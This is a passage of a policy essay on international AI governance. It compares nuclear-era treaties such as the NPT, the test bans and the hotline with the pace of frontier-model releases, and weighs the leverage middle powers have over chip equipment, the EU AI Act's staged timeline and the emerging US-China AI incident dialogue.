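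Campaigners for limits start from the premise that a system nobody can control would endanger every country, so even a state that plays no part in building it has a strong interest in preventing it. Some have called for international "red lines" at the United Nations or for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two campaigning organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, published a plan for middle powers to stop such development themselves. In Leicht's hostile summary, these countries would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in an allied country. Leicht thinks the plan honestly describes what coercion would require, but that no group of governments would hold to it, because each could gain so much by defecting.

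That is a convincing objection to coercion, but a much weaker one to the kind of influence that the eight non-aligned states had. They were too weak to compel anyone, and the UN could no more overrule a superpower in 1965 than it can now. But they prepared a text and got part of it adopted when the superpowers wanted a treaty for their own reasons. Supporters of red lines similarly argue that governments will need a framework once the politics change, an argument that Leicht reports and dismisses.

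The politics have begun to change. In a November essay described by IBTimes UK, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation with independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, so not every developer would ask Washington to block foreign rules. A British minister can also now defend international limits on frontier models as protection for British pensioners, after the November 2026 cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham says AI tools enabled. Investigators have not established who was responsible for the attack.

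Leicht is right that no middle power, or group of them, can currently make the United States slow down, but that is no reason for them to stop preparing in case it changes its mind. Drafting standards with a few allies is a small burden compared with a trade dispute, and testers need many of the same methods to protect their own countries. Leicht also allows that middle powers in a position of strength might once again affect AI development.

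### Joint leverage over chip equipment

Chipmaking equipment is the most likely source of such strength. Leicht accepts that countries with an important place in the chip supply chain have leverage, but calls using it to halt AI "economically suicidal". Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes export controls on ASML's machines as an appealing "desperation move", even if they go against the strategic economic interest of the Netherlands and the EU.

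Suppose the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea stopped supplying chipmakers until Washington agreed to limit the largest training runs. The Dutch company ASML could cut off the most advanced chip-printing machines alone, so the other three countries would add some pressure but matter mainly because they would share the burden of American retaliation. The embargo would hurt the group's own companies early, because ASML's largest customers for these machines include Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, as well as TSMC in Taiwan. All three would stop receiving new machines long before an American developer ran short of chips. Machines already in their factories would keep working. ASML could bring on the shortage sooner by refusing to maintain them, but this would hurt the same companies.

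The United States could retaliate within days by stopping exports of the American parts in ASML's machines, raising tariffs or withdrawing access to frontier models. Japan and South Korea also depend on American forces for their defence, and the Netherlands and Germany depend on NATO. Washington could break the group by offering just one member an exemption. If each of the four governments had an 80 per cent chance of holding out, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all four holding out would be 41 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 66 per cent. In reality, one defection would make the next more likely.

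EU members have partial protection against retaliation. Since December 2023, EU law has allowed joint countermeasures when another country uses economic pressure against a member, if a qualified majority of governments agrees. This could make the Netherlands harder to isolate, but it does not cover Japan or South Korea. A member government may also still give in if it expects the EU to spend months debating its response.

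The same four governments would find it easier to keep a promise to respond to a cutoff than a threat to start one. They could agree that if Washington withdrew frontier models from one of them for more than, say, 30 days, all four would review the priority they gave to American orders for memory and equipment. Their voters and companies would understand that they were defending access they already had, and they could begin by delaying orders slightly instead of imposing a complete embargo. Washington could still retaliate, but it would have less to gain from a long dispute because it could end the delay by restoring the models. The agreement would do little to protect Britain or Canada unless the four suppliers included them, and those two would need to offer something in return, such as testing expertise or a share of their computing capacity.

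## Treaty negotiations and model release cycles

Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will agree on AI standards in November 2027, a year after he announced his plan. That is fast for diplomacy, but the world's leading AI model changes about every seven weeks. The NPT took more than eight years to negotiate and bring into force, but nuclear diplomacy was sometimes faster. In 1963 the superpowers finished two important agreements within seven weeks of each other.

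### How long the nuclear agreements took

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union held back at first, so the United States drafted a statute with Britain, France, Canada and four other uranium-producing countries. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the drafting in 1956. That autumn a conference of 81 countries settled the text in about five weeks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into existence on 29 July 1957.

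Talks on banning nuclear tests opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and stalled for years over inspections. The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect on 10 October 1963.

The NPT began with an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted unanimously on 4 December 1961. The superpowers then spent years arguing over NATO's plans to share nuclear weapons, and agreed on a common draft only in August 1967. States began signing the treaty in July 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970, once enough of them had ratified it. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, so the treaty had to recognize five nuclear-weapon states rather than the four that existed in 1961.

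Negotiators started work on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests, in January 1994. India blocked the finished text in Geneva in August 1996, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it the following month. Thirty years after it opened for signature, the treaty was still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Of these, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

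### How often the leading model changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of AI capability for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Epoch AI published the finding in *The Epoch Brief* on 8 July 2026, so the count runs to about the end of June.

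A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At that rate, seven weeks of progress adds two points, roughly the difference between Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. When several developers are this close, the lead can change often even if progress is steady, so the seven-week figure reflects competition as much as progress. The ranking is also uncertain, because Epoch AI recalculates every model's score as new results arrive.

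METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks these systems can complete. Its metric, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (METR 2026).

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the tasks used. With METR's previous set, it was 109 days. Changing the set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 per cent and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57 per cent, which made the trend steeper without any change in the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The estimate also leaves out every model released since January.

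### Diplomatic time and model time

The table divides the length of each negotiation by seven weeks. It includes two quick agreements from 1963: the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the final talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

| Agreement | Start | End | Time taken | Seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | In force, July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | 27 |
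| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Geneva talks, October 1958 | In force, October 1963 | 4 years 11 months | 37 |
| NPT | Irish resolution, December 1961 | In force, March 1970 | 8 years 3 months | 61 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Geneva talks, January 1994 | Open for signature, September 1996 | 2 years 8 months | 20 |
| Hotline | End of the Cuban crisis, October 1962 | Signed, June 1963 | Just under 8 months | 5 |
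| Final test-ban talks | 15 July 1963 | 25 July 1963 | 10 days | Less than 1 |

On METR's trend, the time horizon of AI models grows about 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, and about tenfold if it doubles every 109 days. If models could manage one-hour tasks at the start of a one-year negotiation, their successors would manage tasks of 10 to 17 hours by the end.

Extending this trend over the whole period of the NPT gives absurd results that vary widely with the doubling time. One hour would become nearly two million years at 89 days per doubling, and about 24,000 years at 109 days. The trend is therefore useful for planning a year or two ahead, but not a decade.

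A treaty that takes years to negotiate can still be up to date if its terms don't depend on technical details. Weapon designers made great advances between 1961 and 1970, but the NPT bans the spread of "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" without defining them, so its terms still applied to new warhead designs. An AI treaty could likewise require developers to report any case in which their agents break into an outside network, and that rule would apply to a model from 2026 or 2036. However, a rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the wrong models within a few years, as training becomes more efficient.

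### Why the 1963 talks were quick

The negotiators in Moscow needed only ten days because their governments had already settled the hardest question. The governments had disagreed for years about how to check a ban on underground tests. On 2 July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, space and under water. Each side could detect most such tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

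The negotiators also had a text to work from, a draft partial ban that the United States and Britain had presented in Geneva in August 1962. The final treaty has only five articles. In Moscow, Harriman gave up an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and obtained a withdrawal clause. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet bloc, but the three governments put that off by promising to discuss it.

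Both leaders had strong reasons to settle. The Cuban crisis had brought them close to war nine months earlier, people in many countries feared radioactive fallout, and Khrushchev's relations with China were collapsing. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, less than two months after the talks ended.

The hotline was simpler, requiring no change in either side's weapons, no inspections and no Senate vote. During the Cuban missile crisis, urgent messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments signed a short memorandum on 20 June 1963 and had the link working by the end of August.

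Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* argues that cooperation on non-proliferation became possible only after incidents and near misses. The two agreements of 1963 fit that argument well, but the IAEA fits it less well because governments finished its statute six years before the Cuban crisis. At the time, the United States hoped to promote civil nuclear power and several other countries wanted to buy it. A frightening AI incident might speed up an agreement, but governments can also reach one when they expect to gain from it.

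The quickly negotiated test ban did not cover underground tests, so the superpowers moved their testing underground, and most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after the treaty. An AI agreement could be negotiated quickly for the same reason if it covered only what outsiders can observe, such as attacks on foreign networks. But it would leave developers free to train and use stronger models inside their own data centres, where much of the danger may arise.

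### What middle powers contributed

Britain was the only middle power at the Moscow talks, and it was there because it tested nuclear weapons itself. In November 1962 the UN General Assembly had recommended that, if the nuclear states could not agree on a complete ban by January, they should ban the same kinds of tests that the Moscow treaty later covered and pause underground tests in the meantime. The nuclear states ignored the proposed pause. The United States and Britain had already drafted a partial ban three months before the Assembly's vote, so the vote probably helped to build support for the idea but did not introduce it.

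Other countries mostly provided practical help with the hotline. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the encryption machines came from Norway, so neither superpower had to show the other its own equipment. These countries could not use the line and had no say in when the superpowers used it.

Middle powers had much more effect on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In 1976 Sweden persuaded the Geneva disarmament conference to set up a group of scientists to study how countries could work together to detect underground explosions. The group ran international trials of seismic data exchange long before the superpowers were ready to negotiate in 1994, and by then much of the technical work on monitoring was done. After India blocked the text, Australia saved it by taking it to the General Assembly.

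The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force, and its stations detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners could prepare similarly by agreeing now on how to test a model or investigate an incident. Unlike seismic stations, they would still need permission to examine a model before its release.

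### How the EU AI Act aged while lawmakers wrote it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal regulated AI systems by how people would use them, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still preparing its amendments. Lawmakers then had to add duties for models that could serve thousands of purposes, and reached a political agreement in December 2023.

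Under the final text, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Few models had passed that threshold when lawmakers chose it, but more than 30 had by mid-2025. Some strong models may also fall below it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with 3 per cent less compute than the threshold, a difference well within the estimate's likely error.

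The Act took effect in stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses begin |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk duties begin, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products begin, a year later than planned |

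The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before most of them were due to start. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. The Commission proposed these duties in 2021, and the last of them will apply more than seven years later. The rules on general-purpose models were added late but started first, partly because they did not depend on the same standards.

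The EU's data protection law also took more than six years from proposal to application, so the speed of AI explains only part of the delay. Twenty-seven governments and a parliament had to agree, and standards bodies then had to work out the details. The Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new law, or decide that a particular model below it poses systemic risk. The Parliament and the member governments have three months to object to a new threshold and can extend that by another three. Three or four leading models can be released and superseded before even this quicker procedure ends, but it is still far better than reopening the Act.

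### Agreements that governments can update

The hotline memorandum put the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the equipment in an annex. The superpowers added satellite links under a 1971 agreement and a fax connection under a 1984 agreement, without having to renegotiate the hotline's purpose. An AI agreement could use the same structure, with the lasting duties in a short treaty and the thresholds, tests and reporting forms in annexes.

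Annexes can still be slow to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists the chemicals subject to its strictest controls in an annex that members can amend by a simplified procedure. After the March 2018 Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding these nerve agents to the list. The members agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal.

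Suppose an AI treaty sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and training efficiency triples every year, the lower rate used earlier for chips. After 20 months, a developer could reach the same capability with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fall outside the rule. If a standing body reset the threshold every six months, the compute needed for that capability would fall by a factor of only about 1.7 between updates. Each new threshold could apply automatically unless, for example, a third of the treaty's members objected within 30 days.

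The IAEA's Board of Governors is a standing body of this kind, and it can approve new inspection methods without amending the agency's statute. Its membership rules favour states with advanced nuclear technology, which has kept Canada and Japan on the board almost continuously. But the board cannot impose everything it approves. In 1997, after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, it approved a model agreement for more intrusive inspections that each state could accept or refuse, and Brazil was among those that refused.

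Governments could base the threshold on a ranking instead of a number, as do China's draft export rules, which set it at the world's top ten. Such a threshold never needs adjusting, but it would release a dangerous model from controls as soon as ten better ones existed, even though the model would be just as capable as before. A list of dangerous capabilities would avoid that problem if testers could agree on how to measure them.

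Supplier countries can agree on export control lists without a treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven of them, including Canada, Japan and West Germany, began meeting in London to agree which nuclear exports should require safeguards. They published common guidelines in 1978, and each government applied them through its own export law. In 1992 the enlarged group added goods with both civil and nuclear uses, after Iraq's purchases had shown that the guidelines didn't cover them. This method suits middle powers better for chipmaking equipment, which some of them sell, than for frontier models, which they mostly buy. However, the group works by consensus, so a single member can block an update.

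Agreements with an end date give weaker members a scheduled chance to bargain. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995, the nuclear states wanted a permanent extension, and other members used the extension conference to obtain a commitment to finish negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline. But by making the NPT permanent, the other members gave up the chance to use its expiry to bargain again. Expiry can also harm everyone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in February 2026 without a replacement.

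For AI, a two-year agreement with a required review would probably work better than a permanent treaty or one that lapsed. The old terms could stay in force for six months if the review ran late. A standing body would be harder to obtain, since the Carolina Principles advise against new ones, but annexes and supplier lists do not require one.

### Where the US–China AI dialogue stands

The United States and China are trying to set up something close to the 1963 hotline. In May 2026, after Trump's state visit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (SCMP, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led the first round in September, during trade talks in New York, according to a Commerce Ministry statement on Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news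 site.

Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They match closely, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" rather than AI and promised the next exchange "by November", where Beijing said "in November".

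The statements left most practical questions open. In October, a social media account linked to Chinese state television set out a possible agenda in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a country failed to report. Bessent described a looser exchange on 10 November in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), saying he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release.

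Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to rented chips, and Beijing objected.

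The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News then reported that the second round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is the only source for that date, and it is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 in Miami in December. Military contacts were more regular. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), although a separate memorandum on preventing military accidents was progressing slowly.

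By early December, nearly seven months after Trump's visit to Beijing, the AI channel had not yet taken longer than the US-Soviet hotline, which took just under eight months from the end of the Cuban crisis. But the 1963 negotiators had a much easier task, because leaders could use the hotline for any message, whereas an AI channel needs rules for what to report. In mid-November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the channel.

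The governments may also learn of an incident too late. OpenAI, for example, told Australia about the June intrusion into its health website only in September. During a similar delay, Washington would have nothing to pass on to Beijing, even if the channel worked perfectly. In October the United States demanded that developers report security incidents, which should help if the developers notice them.

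Brookings recommends regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments instead of a negotiation over concessions. It considers even an agreement on red lines for cyberattacks and model theft too ambitious for the next phase. Expert meetings are a sensible starting point while Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation". The Swedish-inspired group of seismic experts shows that such work can be useful years later, but its members came from many countries and the AI dialogue includes only two.

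A middle power therefore has no assurance that it will hear about an incident affecting its own networks. The Chinese state-linked account suggested giving more countries a voice, but neither superpower has promised to do so. Australia or Britain could ask for something smaller, such as notice within 48 hours when either superpower reports an incident involving Australian or British systems. The superpowers could add that to the channel's operating rules without a new treaty.
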